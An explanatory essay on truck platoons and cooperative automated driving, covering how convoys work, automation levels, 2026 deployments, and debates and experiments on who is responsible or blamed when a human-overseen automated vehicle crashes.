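# Human oversight and direct driver control in cooperative automated driving: tracing responsibility to people

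## Cooperative driving, the people involved and the meanings of responsibility

In cooperative automated driving, automated vehicles exchange data with each other or with road infrastructure and coordinate their movements. The best-known form is the truck platoon, a convoy linked by radio in which the following trucks automatically copy or respond to the leader. Hauliers hope platoons will save fuel, and that newer versions with nobody in the following trucks will also save on wages.

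In an ordinary truck, one person steers and brakes, so after a crash there is an obvious person to question first. A platoon spreads that work over several people and computers. One response is human-in-the-loop oversight, in which software drives while a person monitors, advises, approves or can take over. It is an open question whether this makes it easier to say who answers for what the trucks do, compared with having a driver at the wheel. Much of the theory on this question comes from one research group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

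### How a three-truck platoon works

*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of three identical trucks in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The lead driver steers the first truck while adaptive cruise control manages its speed, using a radar or laser sensor to measure the distance to whatever is in front and software to adjust the throttle and brakes. The trucks behind have lane-keeping software and, in a typical platoon, cooperative adaptive cruise control, which adds radio messages about each truck's position, speed and acceleration (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, *Safety evaluation of mixed traffic flow with truck platoons*).

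When the lead driver brakes, the first truck transmits its deceleration almost at once, and the second truck's computer can apply the brakes before its own radar has measured a shrinking gap. The third truck does the same, though how it receives the message depends on the design. In the model that Jiang and colleagues use, each follower communicates with its neighbours, while other systems link every follower to the leader. Radar and cameras keep working throughout. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* describes followers that do not use GPS, because the signal fails in places such as tunnels. According to the same paper, platoons are usually limited to three or four trucks, since a convoy of large trucks easily reaches 100 metres.

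The radio link makes possible a short time headway, which is the time a vehicle takes to cover the distance to the vehicle in front. At 80 km/h a truck covers 22.2 metres a second, so a headway of 0.6 seconds is a gap of about 13 metres and 0.3 seconds is about 6.7 metres. Two seconds, a common rule of thumb for human drivers, would be about 44 metres.

Simple arithmetic shows why those gaps are too short for a human driver. If both trucks brake equally hard from the same speed *v*, but the follower starts *t* seconds late, the gap shrinks by *v* × *t* because the follower keeps its full speed during the delay. The gap was originally *v* × headway, so the trucks collide if the delay is longer than the headway. At a headway of 0.6 seconds, the follower must start braking within 0.6 seconds of the leader, or sooner if it carries a heavier load or has weaker brakes. Calvert and colleagues note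 that this is close to basic human reaction time. In an emergency stop, the following driver therefore has no more control than a passenger, whatever their official role. Slower takeovers, in which a person has some seconds to resume control, raise separate problems.

The benefit is lower air drag. In tests that Jiang and colleagues cite, the leading truck used up to 6% less fuel and those behind it used up to 10% less.

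### Automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the numbered levels of automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 1 software handles either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, and the driver watches the road. SAE calls these two levels "driver support systems", as its newsletter *SAE Update* (2021) reports, and reserves "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, where software performs the whole driving task. At level 3 a person must take over when the system asks. At level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to a safe state without anyone's help, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Level 5 has no such limits.

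Calvert and colleagues placed the platoons of 2021 at automation levels 1 and 2. ENSEMBLE, a European project for convoys of trucks from different brands, settled on two kinds of platooning. In "supported" platooning, the driver of a following truck watches the surroundings and is the fallback if something fails. In "autonomous" platooning, the system does both.

The limits of an operational design domain are clearer on paper than on the road. After roadworks, lane markings may be missing for a short stretch, so a system that needs them leaves its domain and re-enters it, possibly too fast to warn anyone. Worse, a sensor can misread a scene without registering a fault, so the software keeps running in conditions it cannot handle. Calvert and colleagues doubt that any written domain can cover every such case.

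An SAE level describes a single vehicle's equipment. Three trucks in one platoon can be at three different levels, and those levels do not determine which truck's plan the others follow.

### Cooperation classes and who decides

SAE International has a second scheme for cooperative driving, and the current edition is *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). The online glossary of FAME, an EU-funded project, reproduces definitions from the 2021 edition in *CDA cooperation classes* (2024) and in an entry for each class: *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) and *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025). The right-hand column below applies these definitions to the three trucks.

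| Class | What the sender transmits | Who decides what the receiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, status sharing | Its position and speed, and what its sensors detect | The receiver, which may ignore the data | The first truck sends its speed |
| B, intent sharing | Its own next planned action | The receiver, which need not act on the plan | The first truck announces a lane change |
| C, agreement seeking | Proposals, acceptances and refusals | The parties together, though any of them may later depart from the plan | An automated fourth truck asks the third for a gap |
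| D, prescriptive | An instruction | The sender, under an understanding reached beforehand | A fleet centre orders an automated third truck to drop back |

In classes B and C, every party must still drive competently whatever the others do, so agreeing to a plan does not excuse a party that follows it into a barrier. In class D, someone else decides, typically a road authority or a fleet operations centre, and does not need consent when giving the order. SAE International's *J3256_202403 Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) details one such case, in which roadside equipment directs automated vehicles as they merge.

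A human lead driver fits this scheme badly. Under FAME's definitions, a vehicle that a person directly controls can share its status and intent but cannot take part in class D, and class C also excludes such vehicles. Read literally, these definitions mean that the lead driver of a platoon never orders the followers to do anything. The first truck broadcasts, and software in the second truck applies a rule for copying the first. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) makes a similar point from an engineering perspective, noting that automated followers must continually decide how closely to follow, when to intervene and how far to rely on the human leader. Engineers wrote the rules for those choices long before the trip, so saying that the lead driver "controls the platoon" overlooks their role.

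### The people who can influence a platoon

The psychologist John Michon's three levels of driving (1985), which Calvert and colleagues adopt, help to identify each person's role. The strategic level is planning where to go, when and by which route. The tactical level is manoeuvring, such as changing lanes or leaving room for merging traffic. The operational level is moment-to-moment steering, accelerating and braking, which is what being in control of a vehicle has traditionally meant. SAE's driving task covers the tactical and operational levels but not trip planning.

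In a lone truck the driver does nearly all the tactical and operational work. A platoon divides it among people who may never meet:

- The lead driver has operational control of the first truck and, through the radio link, sets the speed of the others. In the more automated designs the lead driver also makes their tactical choices.
- Following drivers still steer in the simplest systems. In others they only monitor, or ride along as a fallback, and some convoys have none.
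- Remote staff watch or advise from a distance. At a mail centre in western China, according to iChongqing's *From Test Grounds to Worksites, China Scales Up Real-world Deployment* (2026), one safety operator in a control room dispatches several driverless trailers at the same time.
- The haulage company picks the route and the delivery slot, loads the trucks and trains the drivers.
- Designers fix the headway, the braking rules, the limits of the operational design domain and the moment at which the system asks a person for help.
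- Traffic authorities paint the lanes, close them for roadworks and say where platoons may run.
- Lawmakers decide whether a following truck needs a person in it at all.

The last four act hours or years before a crash, mostly at the strategic level or by setting the conditions under which everyone else acts. Their distance from the driving is a poor guide to how much they contributed to the crash. For example, a designer who shortens the headway from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds halves the time available for every emergency stop the system will make.

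### What "responsible" can mean

Calvert and colleagues send their three trucks into roadworks that close the right-hand lane. The lead driver sees the closure but expects the software to change lanes. Growing worried, the driver swerves left a few tens of metres before the barrier and gets through. The swerve is too sharp for the second truck's software to repeat, so it asks its own driver to take over, with about 30 metres left at 20 metres per second. That is 1.5 seconds. The second truck hits the works and the third follows it in. (The case is invented, and not quite consistent: the lead driver has the steering at the start and yet later takes it back.)

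Who was responsible? The word covers several things here.

Causal responsibility belongs to whatever made a difference to the outcome, including machines. The late swerve, the limits of the software and the layout of the roadworks all contributed. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. A person normally deserves blame only if they could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. The second truck's driver was also a cause but had 1.5 seconds to act, and it is hard to blame anyone for failing in that time. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or a court assigns, and it can differ from the other two, as when an owner must pay for damage without being at fault.

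Responsibility can also change during a trip. Calvert and colleagues separate active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, from passive responsibility, which is answering for it afterwards. A lone driver has both for one vehicle throughout. In a platoon, they argue, the lead driver can bear both for the whole convoy while the platooning system is engaged, but for only one truck as soon as it disengages. They add that a driver who does not know the duty is theirs will pay less attention beforehand and deserve less blame later, and may also face less legal liability. The legal claim needs qualifying, because ignorance of wrongdoing can defeat some criminal charges, but a civil negligence claim usually depends on what a reasonable driver would have done.

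Accountability also differs from liability, although writers on automated driving often conflate the two. People are accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to someone entitled to ask, and liable if they must pay compensation or accept a penalty. A haulage company might have to account for how it trained the second driver without owing anything, and a vehicle's owner might have to pay a large sum despite having little to explain.

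A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers dispute how common such gaps are and whether they matter. Naming someone as liable in advance does not by itself close a gap, and Calvert and colleagues think doing so is often unreasonable when that person plainly lacked control. Which duties the law should assign before a platoon sets off is a separate question.

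### What runs on the roads in 2026

Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, an American defence contractor, has come close to the textbook arrangement on public roads. Today's Trucking's *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* reports that in 2026 the company took race equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, to a naval base in San Diego for a NASCAR event. A person drove the lead truck, and the follower matched its steering, braking and speed with a safety rider on board. The trip carried real freight but was a demonstration, the second after a run to Indianapolis in 2025. It needed at least two people for two trucks, so it saved no labour.

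Ohio and Indiana have been running a publicly funded pilot on Interstate 70, where two trucks with platooning technology started in April 2025. The three trucks that joined in March 2026 have features such as lane keeping and automatic braking, and professional drivers stay in the seats, according to Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026).

Chinese companies are trying to remove the drivers from the following trucks in a convoy, a format they call "1+N" because one driven truck leads several automated ones. Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles* lists the main projects, all of which are in testing or development. Pony.ai, a self-driving company, received approval in December 2024 for tests on highways linking Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody required at the wheel of the trucks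 behind. It has also developed a "1+4" version with the equipment maker SANY. The developers themselves estimate that "1+4" lowers the cost per kilometre by 29% and raises operating profit by 195%. In August 2026 Geely Farizon and Trunk Technology ran five electric trucks as a convoy at a test facility in Shandong. Trans.INFO describes the format as a way to introduce automation where the rules still require a human in control, which is a regulatory reason for having a lead driver, separate from safety or clear responsibility.

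The port of Yangshan, connected to Shanghai by a long sea bridge, is harder to classify because its automated trucks are still on trial but already move a lot of cargo. A platoon programme began there in 2020, and Jiang and colleagues write that it has been on trial among ordinary cars and trucks on the bridge since December 2022. Gasgoo's *Shanghai's Fully Unmanned Driving Operation Mileage Exceeds 5,000 km in 2025* cites Shanghai's official report that the port's automated trucks carried 636,000 standard container units and drove more than 800,000 km, of which just over 5,200 km were fully unmanned.

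The total distance looks wrong, because it comes to about 1.3 km per container unit on a route whose bridge alone is more than 30 km long. An earlier government page, Lin-gang Special Area's *Utopilot completes 7 million km of commercial autonomous trucking in Yangshan*, reports a distance nearly nine times as long for a single developer. A misplaced digit in translation may be the cause, since Chinese counts large numbers in ten-thousands. Fully unmanned driving makes up less than 1% of either total.

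Bao Weidong, an engineer at the truck maker Shaanxi Automobile, told iChongqing that China's intelligent trucks are still between pilot projects and large-scale commercial use. The software assists a driver on long highway routes, while trucks in ports, mines and logistics parks run by themselves. Bao said that the rules for determining liability, among other things, still need work.

Aurora Innovation's automated trucks in Texas do not follow a leader. They began regular freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with no human operator on board, according to *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). By October 2026 they had covered more than 500,000 driverless miles in commercial service, Financial Express reports. This is automated driving without a platoon, and SAE, in its text on cooperation, avoids suggesting that automation needs cooperation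 to be safe. Aurora's competitor Kodiak already hauls sand without drivers in the Permian Basin oilfields, but on the Dallas–Houston highway it is still testing with a safety observer in the cab and plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Anyone who wants a person to lead a convoy therefore has to justify it when a commercial service already runs without a human operator on board.

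## Choosing between direct driver control and human oversight

One possible justification for having a lead driver is accountability. If a convoy hurts someone, the police and the victim's family can question the lead driver, as they could the driver of an ordinary truck. Whether the comparison holds depends on why ordinary drivers are so easy to hold responsible.

### What a single driver provides

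The traditional view of control is based on a physical link between driver and vehicle. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) describes operational control as a tight and clear causal connection between a person and a vehicle that are close together in space and time. When a driver turns the steering wheel, the steering gear turns the front wheels and the truck changes direction. The driver also watches the road and chooses the manoeuvre.

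One person therefore has the duty to avoid a crash and bears the blame for failing to. Investigators rarely have to ask who was driving, so they can focus on what the driver could see and whether there was time to stop.

Responsibility for a crash has not always depended on how someone was driving. In November 2024, a wheel came off a dump truck near Chilliwack, British Columbia, and hit an oncoming SUV. Lu and colleagues class the crash as a mechanical failure but call it entirely preventable with a proper pre-trip inspection, and the police charged the driver. Any fault lay in the inspection rather than the steering. Supporters of human oversight want to extend this idea by giving someone a duty and holding that person to it even though software does the driving.

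### How a platoon separates the wheel from the control

A driver following in a platoon still has a steering wheel but loses most of the influence it used to give. In the procedure Calvert and colleagues described in 2018, a driver who wants to join a platoon closes in from behind and sends a request, which the lead driver accepts. Software then takes over the joining truck's steering and speed and shortens the headway to 0.3 seconds. Its driver can let go of the wheel and should now monitor the truck, though the trailer ahead blocks most of the forward view.

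The same paper uses an invented story to show how this affects blame. John leads a highly automated platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he plans to take the next one, but he tells nobody for fear of losing face. A few of the drivers behind him notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others do not notice and end up stranded with John in a provincial town. Mr Bos, the chief executive, fires everyone who arrived late because he thinks that having a working steering wheel put each of them in control.

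Calvert and colleagues think Mr Bos is unfair. The trucks responded to John's plans, not those of the people sitting in them, so only John really controlled where the platoon went. They add that even the drivers who caught the exit were, in a way, lucky.

That last step seems too strong. Those drivers were paying attention, and a missed exit, unlike an emergency stop, leaves some seconds to act. Although sustained monitoring is hard for anyone, Mr Bos has at least an arguable complaint against a driver whose only task was to monitor and who missed the exit, but he would have none against the same driver after an emergency stop. Whether a following driver controls the truck depends on how fast the event unfolds, so the answer can change during a trip.

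Lead drivers have the opposite problem, because they move trucks that other people sit in. John is an easy case, since he chose the route, hid his choice and knew that others would follow. But lead drivers also set the speed of trucks whose brakes and loads they cannot see. Calvert and colleagues want lead drivers to receive continuous information about the other trucks and the state of their drivers, and hold that without it a lead driver lacks proper control of the platoon. In 2021 Calvert and colleagues noted that most jurisdictions still treated each driver as responsible for their own vehicle, which in a platoon can mean holding the person with the least influence over a truck responsible for it.

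### Four arguments for keeping a person involved

Supporters of human-in-the-loop oversight tend to run several arguments together. They are worth separating, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most common argument is that people can make sense of situations that engineers did not foresee, such as improvised signs at roadworks or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. This argument is mainly about safety. It bears on accountability only indirectly, in that someone who could have understood the situation and acted can fairly be blamed for not acting.

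Another argument is that somebody should owe an explanation after a fatal crash. Software cannot apologise to a bereaved family or go to prison. If a person has agreed beforehand to answer for the convoy, the family has someone to ask, even if the answer is that the software braked late and nobody could have stopped it. This is a real benefit, but that person does not have to be on the road. A safety director with access to the data could give a better explanation than a lead driver who did not see what happened two trucks back.

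A duty may also encourage care, since people who know they are in charge pay more attention. That can only work if they can perform the duty. A following driver who is told to prevent a collision in an emergency stop may worry about it but can do nothing useful.

Finally, when a driver is visible, the public and the authorities know whom to approach. This has had some influence on policy. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared American rules for weapons and for vehicles between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 the federal Department of Transportation no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needed a human driver, while some states required human control by law, for instance in the form of a safety driver.

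Firlej and Taeihagh separate direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can rely on it. They cite an American delegation's point, made at international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgment. A remote worker who approves every lane change a truck proposes would be in the same position. An investigator could easily identify that worker but would learn little about who had made the decision.

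### The 2026 case for human-led platoons

Lu and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick in Canada recently argued in detail for human-led platoons, which they see as a middle stage between driver assistance and trucks with nobody on board.

They begin with 53 major truck accidents in North America between 2021 and 2026, which they collected from official investigation reports and news coverage and sorted by cause. Truck drivers' conduct caused 31 of the accidents (58.5%) and other road users caused 13 (24.5%). The remaining nine were due to mechanical failure, bad weather or other causes. The truck drivers' failings included fatigue, following too closely, misjudging icy roads and running stop signs.

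These numbers are better evidence for automation than for a human leader. But nearly every truck on the road in those years had a human driver, so human error would dominate the list however well the software performed. The sample also has no figure for distance driven, so it gives no crash rate for comparison. Putting a tired driver at the head of a platoon doesn't make the driver less tired. If one person leads a platoon of four trucks and makes as many mistakes per kilometre as before, there are a quarter as many mistakes per truck-kilometre, but in the worst case each one affects all four trucks. Any gain has to come from the followers' own sensors detecting what the leader missed.

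The argument for a human leader is that software still handles some conditions badly. Lu and colleagues list complex roadworks, faded markings, unusual merges and, above all, winter. Snow hides lane markings, scatters the pulses from laser sensors, and lengthens stopping distances by an amount that software struggles to estimate. Remote roads also have poor maps and patchy connections. An experienced driver can judge conditions from the texture of the snow or the drift of the wind. When conditions fall outside its operational design domain, software can stop the truck, but a truck parked on the shoulder is also a hazard.

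They also see a benefit for development, because following a leader is easier than driving alone. A company can start with followers and extend the same software step by step until each truck can drive by itself. This is plausible, and the driverless service in Texas does not refute it, since Texas has little of the weather that worries them. But the argument rests on engineering judgment, and they report no trial in which a human-led platoon did better than driverless trucks on the same road.

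Lu and colleagues' paper has almost nothing on accountability. They write that platooning "distributes cognitive and control responsibilities" across people and machines, but by "responsibilities" they mean tasks. They do not discuss who would answer for a crash or pay for it. Spreading tasks over more parties would, if anything, make it harder to work out who should.

They assume some of the points their argument depends on. They state, without a survey or experiment, that a visible professional in the lead truck reassures other road users and may ease regulatory approval. But a motorist alongside the last truck of a 100-metre convoy cannot see the lead driver. They also assume that the leader's good judgment reaches the trucks behind, but in the roadworks example the second truck's software could not repeat the leader's swerve. Finally, they expect the human role to shrink as the technology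 matures, so if people know whom to hold responsible because of the lead driver, that clarity would be temporary.

*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, by Li, Yu and Lu, describes a design in which each following truck's software scores the lead driver's reliability. The score depends on how steadily the person drives, whether they obey traffic rules and how well they adapt to conditions such as rain. A follower closes up when the score is high and drops back when it is low. When the followers perform well, the lead driver trusts them more and monitors them less. Li, Yu and Lu treat this as part of a beneficial loop, because a relaxed driver drives more smoothly. But it complicates accountability, because the lead driver is supposed to provide the oversight. The model is conceptual, with simulated examples, so we don't yet know whether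 real lead drivers would behave this way.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Perhaps nobody is responsible for some crashes. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic version of this argument, starting with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for the results. If it does something the manual does not describe, such as failing to stop when the operator brakes, the operator did not have enough control to be blamed, and attention turns to the manufacturer.

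A machine that keeps learning does not fit this scheme. Its behaviour changes with experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it, and neither has enough control to be blamed fairly. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Matthias's argument does not fit a basic platoon very well, because the second truck copies the first by a fixed rule whose effects engineers can work out in advance. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for a crash there, a likelier cause is a poor division of work between driver and software, such as handing a truck to a driver with 1.5 seconds left. Calvert and colleagues identify this kind of poor division as one source of responsibility gaps. Matthias's argument has more force when the following trucks use machine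 learning to recognise obstacles or rate the lead driver. Even then, it matters whether the software keeps learning on the road or the company freezes it after training and testing, because engineers can at least test a frozen system.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who replied to Matthias into people who doubt that gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who accept them and worry. Simpson and Müller are in the second group. As Calvert and colleagues summarise their view, people keep putting up buildings and bridges, which sometimes collapse in ways nobody could predict or control, because the benefits are large enough. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further, arguing that some gaps are welcome because, when every option involves a serious wrong, handing the choice to a machine can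 spare a person a burden that nobody should have to carry.

The bridge comparison is weaker for platoons than it looks, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas a motorist in the lane next to a platoon takes on part of the risk while the haulier keeps the savings. Tolerating a gap in blame would be easier to defend if injured people received compensation without having to prove fault.

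Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. On this view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes demanding reasons, criticising and changing what we expect of each other, and it can extend to new technology. After a platoon crash, the family could demand an explanation from the haulage company and the software developer, just as families already demand explanations after train crashes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues, partly in line with Tigard, that autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

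Tigard's reply matches experience, in that people usually find someone to blame after a serious crash. But if they reliably find someone, it may be the wrong person.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm's 2018 reply bears more directly on oversight. He treats automated driving as a joint activity in which people are the senior partners. He assigns responsibility to the people who supervise the vehicle, because it pursues goals that people have set and its supervisors can stop it or change how it works. They need not be on board, and for some vehicles they are company staff who monitor performance and update the software.

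This view fits a platoon better than the idea of a responsibility gap, but it relies on supervisors who can intervene. In an emergency stop, a following driver is nominally a supervisor but cannot intervene. The lead driver, remote staff and the developer's engineers can also all supervise a platoon at once. The practical difficulty may then be that too many people are responsible and each can blame another.

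Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), suggest that much of this dispute repeats an older one about "reactive attitudes", the feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to each other's conduct. If so, better facts about trucks will not settle whether responsibility gaps exist, though they can settle the narrower question of whether the people blamed for a crash could have prevented it.

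### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes a disproportionate share of the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, uses the idea in this sense.

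This directly challenges supporters' argument that oversight improves accountability by making clear whom to ask after a crash. Elish worries that people will question the overseer and look no further. Adding an overseer can therefore lead people to blame the wrong person for a crash that would otherwise have had nobody to blame, without giving anyone more control.

In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large review the literature on partly automated cars and repeat a warning that drivers may end up with "none of the control but all of the accountability". They call this a responsibility gap too, which is confusing because in this case people do hold somebody responsible. They argue that accident investigators tend to examine each subsystem separately. If the sensors, brakes and software all worked as designed, investigators are left with "human error" as the explanation.

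Banks and colleagues use the example of the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in Florida in May 2016, when neither the car nor its driver braked for a trailer crossing the road. They report that the American road safety regulator concluded that human error was the primary cause. A separate investigation found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. The driver had plainly ignored the instruction to keep hold of the wheel, so some blame seems fair, but a system that allowed this for most of the journey is also part of the explanation. Banks and colleagues cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who thinks a finding of human error should be the starting point of an investigation.

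### Experiments on blame

Two sets of experiments test whether ordinary people assign blame in the way Elish describes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues ran five studies in which American participants read about invented crashes that killed pedestrians. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

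In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, by a margin of 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. It hardly mattered whether that driver was a person or a machine, so people do not always blame the human.

The pattern changed when both drivers failed, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver doing nothing. Participants in every study then blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied widely.

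| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions of cars shared by a person and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas with one or five pedestrians at risk | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

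The representative sample deserves the most weight, and the difference in that sample is less than three points out of 100. The difference is statistically reliable and has the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but on its own it would not show that the public treats human drivers badly.

In the first two studies, having a human partner reduced the blame that went to the machine and its maker, even though the machine's failure was the same each time. In the second study, a machine that failed to swerve received 75.6 points when it drove alone, 59.5 when it was the main driver with a person on standby, and 48.5 when the person drove and the machine was on standby. In the first study, a machine received 68 points when its partner was another machine and 57 or 53, depending on its role, when its partner was human.

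This is a problem for using oversight to ensure accountability. Once a person has a duty to catch the software's mistakes, any mistake that leads to a crash is also one the person failed to catch. Oversight therefore turns crashes in which only the software erred, which people judge fairly sensibly, into crashes in which both erred, for which people blame the manufacturer less.

Awad and colleagues draw a similar lesson for policy. They expect juries to put too little pressure on manufacturers and suggest that national safety rules may have to make up for it. They also suspect that people might learn to avoid blame, for example by not correcting a machine's wrong override. If that happened, fear of blame would make overseers less careful, the opposite of what the argument from duty predicts.

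Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people take into account what the driver could actually do. Most of the team works at Delft, the university behind much of the theory, so the study is not independent of it, but anyone can repeat the method. The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online and kept 238 after attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and prompted its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed, and the car crashed.

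In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either on purpose (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or by a wandering mind. Participants rated how aware Robyn was, whether Robyn could have dealt with the situation, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated a distracted Robyn as much less aware of the situation, and a less aware Robyn as less able to take over, but these ratings had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than the driver's on the 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Distraction raised Robyn's share somewhat, but whether the distraction was deliberate made no difference. Participants also did not shift blame to the manufacturer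 when Robyn was less able to act.

The comments suggest why. Many participants reasoned that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, should have known from the manual that it could fail, and had therefore accepted the duty to supervise it. This position is coherent and not just a bias, because a person can deserve blame for becoming distracted even if, once distracted, they could do nothing. The argument is weaker when a driver's mind wanders during a monotonous task, and it fails when an attentive driver had no time to react.

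Some details call for caution. In the published wording, Robyn does not pay attention "for a few seconds" in the long daydream, while the long deliberate distraction lasts a few minutes. If participants read that wording, the study was a poor test of whether the length of a distraction matters. Half the participants were 25 or younger, and 201 of them rarely or never drove a partly automated car. Beckers and colleagues also did not tell them how badly people supervise automation, and it is unknown whether doing so would change the ratings.

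The gap between driver and machine is far larger here than in the studies by Awad and colleagues. One possible reason is the takeover request. Robyn's car issued one and got no response, whereas a standby driver in the earlier studies had only a general duty to intervene. If that is the reason, following drivers are badly exposed to blame, because the second truck's driver in the roadworks example received a last-second request. But the two teams used different questions and samples, so this explanation is a guess.

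Later research seems to have refined this picture without overturning it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* reports that people assign less responsibility to the human as automation increases, partly because they see the human as less able to control the vehicle, though they still assign some even at high levels of automation. The survey also cites an analysis of social media comments in which the public blamed the automated system, the driver and the publicity promoting the vehicle.

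This result can be reconciled with Beckers and colleagues' finding that ability made no difference, provided people look mainly at whether there is a steering wheel and give little thought to whether anyone could have grabbed it in time. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier experiments consistent with this explanation, in which people shifted the blame to the car or its maker when the car had no controls for its occupant.

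Participants in all these experiments answered questions about short, invented stories, whereas real verdicts depend on evidence, lawyers and instructions to the jury. The stories used by Awad, Beckers and their colleagues were also only about cars. None included a professional driver with an employer and a delivery slot, or a person in a truck that was copying another driver's truck.

### Whether better design answers the objection

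Defenders of oversight can accept all this evidence and attribute the problem to the design. If a driver takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, the remedy is to give the driver a role that a person can perform. Banks and colleagues take this view, arguing that designers have a moral duty to consider how automation affects the person supervising it. They conclude that drivers must stay in the loop at all times. Beckers and colleagues mention shared control, in which the driver and software operate the same controls together, as one way to do this.

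For platoons, Calvert and colleagues recommended in 2021 intensive driver training modelled on airline pilots' training, and software that keeps a truck driving safely outside its design limits instead of immediately handing control to the driver. In 2018 they suggested that a truck should follow the leader only while the leader's plan agrees with its own driver's plan. Under that rule, the trucks following John would have taken the correct exit by themselves. Their drivers would have gained control through more automation, which Calvert and colleagues admit is somewhat paradoxical.

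This is a good reply for slow events such as a change of route, but applying it to fast ones means conceding the main point. No display or training course can lengthen a 0.3-second headway, and Calvert and colleagues themselves argued in 2018 that a following driver should not be responsible for the truck's physical movement while it is in the platoon. Good design here means moving the emergency duty from the following driver to someone else, most plausibly the developer. Having a person in the second cab then no longer helps anyone work out who is responsible for an emergency stop.

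If defenders of oversight attribute every failure to bad design, no evidence could count against oversight. To avoid this, they would have to specify good design before a crash, for instance by setting a minimum warning time within which nearly all drivers can respond.

### Comparing the four arrangements

The table below covers manual driving, supervised automation, platoons with a human leader and full automation. Platoons with and without drivers in the following vehicles are listed separately, because removing those drivers changes who can be blamed.

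| Arrangement | Who can act in time | Who knows enough | Whom people are likely to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The driver, in most situations | The driver, apart from hidden faults | The driver |
| Supervised automation | The software at once, the driver after a delay | The developer knows the software's limits; an attentive driver knows the road | Mainly the driver |
| Human-led platoon with following drivers | The lead driver for hazards and routes, the software for emergency braking, following drivers only in slow events | The lead driver sees the road but little of the other trucks; the developer knows the following rules | Probably the lead driver, or a following driver who failed to answer a takeover request |
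| Human-led platoon with empty followers | The lead driver for hazards and routes, the software for everything the leader cannot see | As above, with nobody to notice a problem inside a following truck | Probably the lead driver, as the only person present |
| Full automation | The software, within limits that the company set earlier | The developer and the operating company | The manufacturer or operating company |

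Blame is easiest to assign in the top and bottom rows, where the responsible party has real influence over the vehicle. This weakens the claim that convoys need a lead driver for accountability, because a company already answers for a driverless truck. Some people will still want to hold an individual responsible, and a company could meet that demand by naming one of its managers.

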